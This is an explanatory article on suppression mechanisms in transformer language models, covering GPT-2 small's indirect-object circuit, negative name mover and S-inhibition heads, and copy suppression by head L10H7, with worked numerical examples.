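# Suppression and inhibition in language models, from GPT-2 circuits to attribution graphs

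## Background: how parts of a transformer raise and lower predictions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which make each prediction by adding up the outputs of many internal parts. Some of these parts raise a candidate word's score, and others lower it. Suppression is any contribution inside the model that lowers a candidate word's score or weakens an intermediate quantity that the score depends on.

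Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. They have reported suppression in models of very different sizes, including GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the opening "So long and thanks for", an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, gives the next token "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. Behind every such probability stands a logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

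p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a toy example, the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and some part of the model contributes −1 to the logit for "all".

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 |
| the | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.42 |
| your | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |

Changing only one logit changed all three probabilities. The probabilities of "the" and "your" rose because the total in the denominator shrank, and their ratio to each other stayed the same. A token's probability can therefore rise or fall without any part of the model acting on that token, so researchers usually measure suppression in logits.

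Lowering a token's logit by 1 always divides its odds by e, but the change in probability depends on where the token starts. In the table, "all" loses about 24 percentage points, whereas a token that starts at 99% would drop only to about 97%.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits have no absolute scale (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Raising the logits of "the" and "your" by 1 each would have produced the same final probabilities as lowering the logit of "all" by 1. A part that lowers every logit equally has no effect on the prediction. Many studies therefore report a logit difference, the logit of one token minus the logit of another. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains that this difference has a fixed meaning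 because it equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities.

### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a list of numbers standing for the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds to it twice: first the attention heads add their outputs, then a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network) adds its own. No layer overwrites the vector. In the framework that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, every layer "reads" from this stream by a linear projection and "writes" to it by addition. The final vector is thus a plain sum:

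final vector = embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

To get the logits, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. Multiplication distributes over addition, so each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. Suppose the embedding contributes 0.5 to the logit for "all", one attention head contributes 2.0 and an MLP layer contributes −0.5, for a total of 2. A second head whose output points away from the column for "all" contributes −1, which lowers the logit to 1, as in the table.

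A transformer needs no special machinery for suppression. A head that lowers a token's prediction performs the same operation as one that raises it, but its output has a negative dot product with that token's column of the unembedding matrix. In a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, nearly every component will have a small negative effect on many tokens, and most of these effects are probably incidental. A negative effect alone is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism. A component needs explaining when its effect is large and consistently negative for the same sort of token across many prompts.

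### Attention heads and MLP layers

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for the current position and each earlier one. Each key's dot product with the query, divided by a constant, is that position's attention score. A softmax over positions turns the scores into weights that are never negative and sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the information it reads from those positions, transforms the average, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

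Elhage and colleagues split an attention head's computation into two parts that can be studied separately. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. Attention weights cannot be negative, so when a head suppresses the tokens it attends to, the negative sign comes from the OV circuit.

Elhage and colleagues used a model's weights to examine whether a head's OV circuit tends to raise or lower the logits of the tokens it attends to. They multiplied the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices together, which gives a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every token, including itself, and then computed the eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that there is a set of tokens that raise their own logits when the head attends to them, which is copying. In a random matrix,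 positive and negative eigenvalues should be equally common, but in the one-layer model they examined, 10 of 12 heads appeared to be copying heads. They call this a summary statistic and not a proof, since a matrix with all positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. Still, it gives a useful baseline for recognizing heads that consistently do the reverse, since most heads in that small model appeared to copy.

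MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each typically has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. The simplest version of the function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), uses ReLU in its account of the transformer. Because its activation is never negative, a ReLU neuron can either raise or lower a given token's logit, but not both. Earlier components control the size of this effect and whether it occurs at all.

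### Features

A model's behavior is hard to explain in terms of single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts therefore have to share neurons, and each concept has its own direction in the space of activations.

Researchers try to recover those directions with auxiliary models, the best known of which is the sparse autoencoder. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mapping an activation vector to a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilding the original vector from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and large total activation, so that most entries are zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature. Many features match something a person can name,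 such as a programming language or a grammatical number, though Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of "feature". The features in recent studies of whole computations come from transcoders, related models that approximate what an MLP layer does to its input.

Features usually have a threshold. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a feature's activation equals the sum of the contributions it receives if that sum exceeds the threshold, and is zero otherwise. If the threshold is 1.5 and the contributions sum to 2, the feature is active at 2. A further contribution of −0.4 would lower its activation to 1.6. A contribution of −0.6 instead would bring the sum to 1.4, which is below the threshold, so the feature would go to zero and no longer add anything downstream.

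### Three things a model can lower

Logits, attention scores and feature activations each start as a sum of signed terms, which a nonlinear function then transforms. Suppression can act on any of the three, with different effects.

- **Output suppression** lowers a token's logit by writing directly against it. The −1 in the table is an example. It acts on the final scores, with no later component in between.
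- **Attention inhibition** lowers how much a later attention head attends to some position. An earlier component adds a vector to the stream from which the later head computes its query, and that vector has a negative dot product with the key at the position in question. (It can change the key instead.) If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a contribution of −1 to the first cuts its weight from 0.67 to 0.42, by the same arithmetic as before, and the lost weight goes to the other two. What happens to the prediction then depends on what the later head copies from them.
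- **Feature inhibition** lowers another feature's activation, often below the threshold at which it switches on.

Only output suppression always lowers the prediction of the token it acts on. Attention inhibition may mainly help a rival token by freeing attention for it, and inhibiting a feature that lowers a token's prediction will raise that prediction. When a study reports "inhibition", readers therefore need to check separately what was reduced and how the prediction changed.

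### Direct logit attribution and ablation

Two basic tests recur in this work. Direct logit attribution reads off the terms of the sum described above. One takes the vector that a component adds to the stream and computes its dot product with the unembedding column for a token:

attribution of component c to token w = (output of c) · (unembedding column of w)

A negative result means that the component directly lowers the token's logit. The same formula works for a single neuron, or for the share of a head's output that comes from one earlier position. The formula is approximate because models rescale the residual stream just before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The logit splits into separate contributions only if one holds that scale fixed.

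A bigger limitation of direct logit attribution is that it misses whatever a component does by changing the behaviour of later ones, which includes most attention inhibition and feature inhibition. It can also make the removal of old information look like suppression. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) presents a case of such erasure in a four-layer model and shows that attribution can mislead there. If an early head adds 3 to a token's logit and a later head removes it, the method shows a strong promoter and a strong suppressor, though their contributions cancel.

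Ablation tests a component's causal effect by removing its output, running the rest of the model, and checking what changes. If the component was suppressing a token, that token's logit should go up.

The measured effect of removing a component depends on what replaces its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, found that replacing the output with zero gave noisy results, and suggests that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. The study instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts and so removes only what varies across them. If a head contributes −1 to a token's logit on one prompt and −0.8 on average over the reference set, mean ablation raises the logit by 0.2 and zero ablation raises it by 1, leaving aside any reaction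 from later components. The head would look like a weak suppressor under mean ablation and a strong one under zero ablation. Both results are valid, but they measure different things, so results from two papers are comparable only if their baselines are.

Later components often react to an ablation, and sometimes they offset the damage, which researchers call self-repair. If removing a head should raise a logit by 1 but later components respond by lowering it 0.7, the logit rises by only 0.3 after the ablation. Ferrando and colleagues list self-repair among the reasons it is hard to infer a component's role from interventions. For a suppressor, it is sensible to run both tests and treat any gap between their results as information about the components downstream.

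### Two bodies of work, two sets of units

The studies of GPT-2 from 2022 to 2024 mostly analyzed whole attention heads. They aimed to find circuits, which are subsets of components that together carry out a task. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and researchers could ablate each one and measure the effect on logits or attention weights. Wang and colleagues, for example, found heads that lower the logit of the correct answer.

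From 2025 on, much of the work moved to features and to attribution graphs, which map how the active features and tokens on a single prompt raise or lower one another and the output. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes these graphs as an attempt to reunite the search for circuits with the study of features. Ameisen and colleagues argue for smaller units because a whole head may play many unrelated roles across ordinary text. Their feature sets for Claude 3.5 Haiku ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features.

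Studies of GPT-2 circuits and studies of attribution graphs both report suppression, but a negative number means something different in each. For a head in GPT-2, it is typically a change in a logit, or in the gap between two logits, often averaged over many prompts. In an attribution graph, it can be a contribution to another feature's activation on one prompt, inside a model that stands in for parts of the original. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed when they build a graph, which leaves out the QK circuits, so attention inhibition cannot appear as an edge even if the model uses it heavily. Ablating a head does capture attention inhibition, but it does not separate this from the head's other effects.

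The findings of suppression in GPT-2 and Claude could mean that language models share a general principle of checks and balances, that they have a handful of recurring types of suppression, or that the mechanisms have nothing in common except that each adds a negative term to a sum. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know what each component lowers, under what conditions, and how the model's predictions change without it.

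## Negative name mover heads and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues set out to explain, from input to output, how GPT-2 small performs one narrow task, indirect object identification, and found two very different kinds of suppression. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), and his name appears twice, at positions labeled S1 and S2. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", labeled END. A simple rule for finding the answer is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

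The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in common first names, places and objects. Either Mary or John can come first in the opening clause. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the IO exceeded that of S by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small gave the IO a higher probability than S 99.3% of the time, but the IO's mean probability was only 49%, so most of the remaining probability must go to words other than the two names.

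The model looks less reliable under stricter scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) counted a success only when the first word the model generated was the IO, and found 79.7% accuracy on 300 prompts. Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". A sparse feature labeled for cryptographic keys was active on those prompts, but removing it did not restore accuracy, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. A prompt can fail this test even if the model ranks Mary above John, so the result does not contradict the 99.3%. But it does show that the circuit described below, which explains a preference between two names, does not fully explain what the model writes next.

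### Path patching

Ablation mixes a head's direct effect on the output with its effects through later heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these effects by changing the head's output along only one route. It compares an original prompt with one that has the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name is repeated in this second prompt, and it has no single right answer.

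To measure the route from one head to a chosen receiver, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output taken from the three-name prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and record the value that results at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, inserting only that recorded value at the receiver. Let everything downstream respond normally, and see how far the logit difference has moved.

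The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of another head. When it is the final residual stream, the test measures the head's effect on the logits, excluding effects that pass through later heads. If the logit difference falls, the head was raising the IO's logit relative to the subject's along that route, and if it rises, the head was doing the opposite. Routes through MLPs count as direct here, so the measure is slightly broader than direct logit attribution.

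### Heads that write for and against a name

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. Other papers write 10.7 as L10H7.)

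The three helpful heads are name movers. At END they attend mostly to the IO, with an average attention probability of 0.59, and they copy what they attend to. The more a name mover attends to a name, the further its output points toward that name's column of the unembedding matrix (correlation above 0.81).

To see whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. This simulates the head attending only to the name. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name is among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

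Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way as name movers but write in the opposite direction, so the paper calls them negative name movers. It tests them using the copy score with the sign of the OV matrix flipped, which measures how often the attended name is among the five tokens that the head lowers most. They scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. When the model is about to predict "Mary", these two heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. This is output suppression of the right answer, but the model usually still predicts it because the name movers have a larger effect.

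Later experiments found the same heads with the same signs. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran prompts that differed only in the names and copied the output of one head at a time from one run to the other. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 again did the most to restore the correct answer. Head 9.9 alone recovered 102% of the gap between the runs, while 10.7 had a strong negative effect. The paper mistakenly labels 10.7 a "backup head". In the original circuit, the backup heads are a separate group that copy names when the name movers are removed.

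The same study trained a sparse autoencoder on the task and found features for individual names. Ablating one feature lowered that name's logit by about 0.7, but ablating fifteen together left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The evidence for the heads is stronger than the evidence for any small set of underlying features.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 work out the roles of components in six published circuits, including this one. Its descriptions often matched the human ones. But the model showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues, so this agreement is weak evidence that the roles are right.

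### Heads that redirect the name movers

The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so explaining the model's answer requires explaining why they attend to Mary and not John. Wang and colleagues patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries at END, and four heads had the largest effects: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to the IO. Wang and colleagues called these four the S-inhibition heads.

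The four S-inhibition heads attend from END to S2, the second "John", with an average probability of 0.51. Their output at END becomes part of the name movers' queries and shifts the name movers' attention away from "John". This is attention inhibition, and it favors the right answer because the name movers copy "John" less, which lowers its logit.

The information that John is a repeat comes from three kinds of still earlier heads:

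- **Duplicate token heads** (mainly 0.1 and 3.0) attend from S2 back to S1, the earlier occurrence of the same name.
- **Induction heads** (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) attend from S2 to the token just after S1. They normally continue a repeated pattern, but here their output serves as a sign that the name is a repeat and a pointer to where it first occurred.
- **Previous token heads** (2.2 and 4.11) make this possible by copying information about each token to the position after it.

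This account correctly predicts that the model performs worse when Mary's name is repeated as well. The researchers inserted a sentence about Mary, such as one about her having a good day, before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The mean logit difference then fell to 1.23, and the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the difference was 3.64, so the added length did not cause the drop.

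### What the S-inhibition heads transmit

An S-inhibition head could steer attention away from a particular name ("avoid John") or from a particular place ("avoid the second name"). To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered prompts, in which the name, the position or both no longer matched. The logit differences were:

| Name information | Position information correct | Position information inverted |
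|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position was enough to make the model prefer John on average. Inverting only the name halved its preference for Mary. A simple sum fits the whole table, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position signal is coded as 1 when correct and −1 when inverted. The name signal is coded the same way, with 0 for unrelated names. Both signals have an effect, but the effect of position is more than twice as large.

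The paper did not establish what "position" meant here. The researchers ruled out absolute position, because adding text before the sentence had no effect, and expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two Johns. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and ablated the layer 5 features one at a time. Three features mattered noticeably for the task, and all three were active on repeated words that had earlier come just before or after "and". This suggested that the position signal instead records which side of "and" the first John was on.

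They then tested this idea without using the features. At S2, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with those from another prompt. This prompt had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the subject, but it kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, relative to a baseline with those outputs removed. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. These results revise the original account and suggest that the circuit is more specific to one sentence pattern than "find the duplicate" implies.

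A single direction also captures much of the signal. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) trained a direction in the residual stream at END, after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. They trained it so that swapping the activation along it between prompts with the names in opposite orders would change the model's answer. On new names and templates, the swap made the model prefer the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, which is also close to the direction that most affects whether the name movers attend to IO or S (cosine similarity 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions).

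The same paper shows why this second check was needed. A direction trained in the same way inside the layer 8 MLP cut the logit difference by 47%, even though swapping that MLP's entire activation did not reduce it at all. The intervention had activated a pathway that the model does not normally use. Franco and Crovella (2024) analyzed the model's weights in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* and found that the signals heads exchange on this task often occupy only a few singular vectors of the attention matrices, which is consistent with a compact message.

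How each of the four heads contributes is less clear, since Wang and colleagues patched all four at once. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats this as an open problem and searches every subset of the four for the position and name signals. The word "inhibition" could also mislead. As with logits, only the differences between attention scores matter, so either lowering John's score or raising Mary's would move attention from John to Mary.

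### What happens without each group

The full circuit has 26 heads. With every other head mean-ablated, it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit without the negative name movers or the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. Matching the model's logit difference is therefore a poor test of whether a circuit includes the suppressors, because the effects of leaving out heads that help and heads that hurt can cancel out.

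One of two further tests Wang and colleagues used, minimality, checks whether each head makes a difference once some other set of heads is gone. With 11.10 already removed from the circuit, removing 10.7 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. With 10.7 removed first, removing 11.10 raised it from 3.27 to 4.07. The circuit without its negative heads therefore separates the names better than the intact model does. Removing all four S-inhibition heads lowered the difference to only 0.24.

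| | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Mainly attend to | The second mention of the subject | The indirect object |
| What they lower | The name movers' attention to the subject | The logit of the name they attend to |
| Type of suppression | Attention inhibition | Output suppression |
| Circuit's logit difference without them | 0.24 | 4.07 |

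The S-inhibition heads have a much larger effect together than individually. Keeping just one of the four gave a logit difference between 0.43 (for head 7.3) and 1.01 (for head 8.10). Methods that score components one at a time can therefore overlook them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a fast attribution method drops some of these heads when used to find a small circuit. Using that method only to select a larger initial circuit, and then pruning more carefully, keeps all four.

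A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after losing the same heads. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, including the negative heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Three of the four such sets the paper lists include head 10.7, and two of those three also include 11.10. Each set mixes several kinds of head, so the negative heads may not be the cause, but the circuit clearly doesn't capture part of how the model reacts to losing these combinations.

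### The hedging guess

Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces negative name mover heads, which lower the right answer's logit, because they help the model "hedge" against mistakes that incur a high loss. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is small for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident wrong one.

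Suppose there are two candidate names and the favored one is right 90% of the time. Predicting it with 99% confidence gives an average loss of 0.47, compared with 0.33 at 90% confidence. If the name movers tend to push the model to 99%, a head that lowers the favored name's logit by 2.4 brings confidence down to 90% and reduces the average loss, even though it lowers the right answer's logit 90% of the time.

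A model can solve the task without negative heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a model with one layer and two attention heads learned a symbolic version perfectly. If the negative heads in GPT-2 are useful, they probably help with other text it trained on. Wang and colleagues saw a hint of a wider role, because the negative heads also wrote against the correct next token on repeated sequences of random tokens.

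More recent work shows that head 10.7 responds to the name movers' output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, paired each prompt with a copy in which the two names had changed places, and moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 gradually from their values on one prompt to their values on the other. At each step they measured how much every later head contributed to the logit difference, and fitted a straight line:

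contribution = constant + slope × dose

The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway through the swap and −1 when the swap is complete. A negative slope means a head opposes the name movers' signal more strongly as the signal grows. Seven of the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 of the published circuit fitted such a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. It already opposes the name movers' signal in the intact model, and its opposition weakens in step with that signal.

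The response of the other negative head, 11.10, fit a line only when the researchers also held 10.7 at its swapped value. The slope was then −0.27. So 11.10 seems to respond to the name movers largely through 10.7, rather than working as a parallel copy of it. Across the ten heads, the slope was larger where the name movers' output aligned better with a head's query weights (rank correlation 0.82), while alignment with the key and value weights did not predict the slope. The name movers' output apparently affects where these heads attend. The sample is small, at ten heads on one task, but the result for 10.7 is much larger than its margin of error.

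Head 10.7's opposition grows with the signal, as expected of a hedge, but this does not show that the head lowers the model's overall loss. That depends on how often the token it opposes is wrong. The indirect object is the right answer in all of Wang and colleagues' prompts, so lowering its logit on that dataset can only increase the loss. Testing the guess requires ordinary text, where copying an earlier word is sometimes a mistake.

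## Copy suppression: what head L10H7 does across ordinary text

A word that has already appeared in a text is often a good guess for the next word, but sometimes a bad one. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied how head 10.7 (L10H7) of GPT-2 small affects such guesses on OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data. They found that the head mostly performs what they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, L10H7 attends back to that token and lowers its logit. The other negative name mover, L11H10, does the same to a lesser extent.

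### "All's fair in love and"

The paper's main example is the opening "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers copy a word from the text and predict "love" as the next token. That prediction is now part of the residual stream at "and", the last position.
2. L10H7 computes its query from this stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
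3. The head's OV circuit turns what it reads at "love" into a vector that points away from the unembedding column for "love". The logit of "love" falls.

"War" gains probability only because the head lowers the probability of "love". The head can do this without any information about the proverb, because it only requires a prediction that matches an earlier word. In a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that GPT-2 small completes the phrase as "love and love" when they ablate L10H7.

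Similar cases occur throughout OpenWebText. In a passage about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the head lowers the model's prediction of a second "Adobe" where the next word is "passwords". In another passage, "cocaine and" is followed by "alcohol", and the head lowers the prediction of "cocaine".

To see how typical these cases are, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of tokens where removing the head did the most damage, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

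- Before L10H7 acted, one of the model's ten likeliest next tokens was already in the text. (They read off this early prediction with the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model.)
- That earlier token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the cases they sampled, 80% met all three.

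Most of the benefit comes from what the head writes directly to the logits. Cutting that route raised the average loss by 0.0102 nats from a baseline of about 3.03, while cutting every route through later components raised it by 0.0016. Both increases are small, but L10H7 is one of 144 heads, and its benefit is concentrated in a small share of tokens.

### What the weights show

The account also makes predictions about the head's weights, which one can check for every token in the vocabulary without running any text.

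McDougall and colleagues studied the OV circuit by calculating what L10H7 would write if it attended only to a single token. They represented each token by its "effective embedding", its vector after the first MLP layer. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The pattern was only slightly weaker on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

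For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a residual stream that predicts only that token. They then compared the attention scores of all possible keys. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself scored highest.

The head seems to respond to predictions in particular, but that figure alone doesn't show this. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might attend to any token that resembles the query, whether or not the model is predicting it. To check this, the researchers replaced the query with the token's effective embedding, which imitates a position where the token is present instead of predicted. The matching key's median rank then dropped from first to outside the top 60.

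L10H7 often suppresses a variant of the attended token more than the token itself. In 42% of the pairs of attended and suppressed tokens, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap". The variants have similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52, but the researchers think this explains only part of the effect.

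### Removing everything except copy suppression

A head could have weights that suit copy suppression and still mostly do something else. To test how much of L10H7's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression, then measured how much of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

The copy-suppression-preserving ablation splits the head's output into one vector per earlier position and changes these vectors in two ways:

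- The QK part keeps only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts as the next token. It replaces the rest with their averages.
- The OV part reduces each vector to its component along the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and keeps that component only if it is negative. All that remains is the direct suppression of the attended token.

In the proverb, this leaves the head able to lower "love" by attending to "love", and unable to do almost anything else.

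The researchers scored the result with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence under this ablation) / (divergence under mean ablation)

If mean-ablating the head moved the predictions by 0.100 on average and the gentler ablation moved them by 0.023, the score would be 77%. The actual score on OpenWebText was 76.9%. It was 95.2% with only the QK part in place and 81.1% with only the OV part. So nearly all of the head's effect comes from positions whose tokens the model was already predicting, and most of the shortfall from 100% comes from reducing each vector to a single direction. In the 1% of cases where mean ablation changed the predictions most, the score rose to 88.1%.

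### How much the 76.9% means

The paper's appendices give several reasons to read this figure cautiously, including that it depends on the metric. The ablation retained 82% of the head's effect by net change in loss, but only 45% by absolute change in loss. Errors in opposite directions can cancel only in the net figure.

KL divergence is also insensitive to changes in unlikely tokens. If a head doubles the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.002, the loss falls by 0.69 nats, but the divergence changes by less than 0.001. The ablation discards such effects because it keeps only tokens to which the model already gives high probability. The absolute measure did reach 73.3% in the 1% of cases with the largest changes in loss, so the account describes the head's largest effects on loss well, but not its many small ones.

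The high baseline also makes L10H7's score of 76.9% less impressive. The same ablation recovered more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in layers 9 to 11, although nobody thinks most of them are copy suppressors. L10H7 still scored higher than all of them.

A stricter test gave much worse results. The QK part of the ablation selects which positions to keep but still uses the head's own attention pattern, so it does not test what the head reads to produce that pattern. The first version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), posted a year before publication, recomputed the attention using only the unembedding direction of each earlier token. This recovered just 25% of the effect. Allowing for variants of each token and fitting two extra parameters per vocabulary item raised it to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head attended most to a capitalized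 word. The researchers think these are mostly copy suppression that their method missed.

In their blog post, the researchers admit they had long believed that the unembedding direction was the main input to the head's query, because they had run only experiments that seemed to confirm it. The query's other contents are still unknown. The evidence for what L10H7 does is much stronger than the evidence for how it detects a prediction.

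L10H7 hurts the prediction almost as often as it helps. Ablating it changes the loss by amounts spread almost symmetrically around zero. Most heads in the last layers also hurt the prediction often, typically on more than a quarter of tokens. L8H10 and L9H5 hurt it on a majority of tokens but still reduce the loss on average.

### Anti-induction

Copy suppression also explains a behavior that researchers had treated as separate. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, so after "Barack Obama ... Barack" they predict "Obama". In 2022, Anthropic researchers studying these heads noticed others that did the reverse, attending to the earlier "Obama" and lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

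Copy suppression achieves the same result as a dedicated anti-induction head through a simpler mechanism. The induction heads have already detected the repeated "Barack" and predicted "Obama", so the copy suppression head only has to attend to the earlier "Obama" and lower that prediction. A dedicated anti-induction head would have to find the earlier "Barack" itself and then attend to the next token.

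To test this, the researchers scored heads from several model families on how strongly they wrote against the right token in repeated sequences of random tokens (anti-induction) and against the right name in the indirect object task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and in GPT-2 small, L10H7 scored highest on both. The tasks share almost nothing except that earlier components copy a token, so a common algorithm is a good explanation for the correlation. The correlation is imperfect, though, and some heads in other models suppress copies on ordinary text without showing anti-induction, or the reverse.

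L10H7 probably has no role specific to names, though on the name task it looks like part of a name-finding circuit. It looks harmful there only because copying is always correct on those prompts, so suppressing copying works against the right answer.

### Why such heads might form

Wang and colleagues had guessed that negative heads hedge against mistakes that incur a high loss. Copy suppression makes that guess more specific. Suppose earlier layers give a copied token a probability of 0.9, but such tokens are right only 70% of the time. For simplicity, assume one alternative gets the remaining probability and is right the other 30% of the time. Lowering the copied token's logit by 1.35 changes its odds from 9:1 to 7:3, and its probability to 0.7.

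| | Loss at 0.9 | Loss at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied token is right (70% of cases) | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Copied token is wrong (30% of cases) | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Suppression lowers the average loss by 0.15 nats even though it makes the prediction worse in seven cases out of ten. So the fact that L10H7 hurts almost as many predictions as it helps is not evidence against its usefulness.

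Suppression can also be too strong. Lowering the logit by another 1.35 would bring the probability to 0.38 and the average loss to 0.82, which is worse than no suppression. To be useful, a head has to suppress confident predictions more than weak ones, and L10H7's roughly linear response to the name movers is consistent with this.

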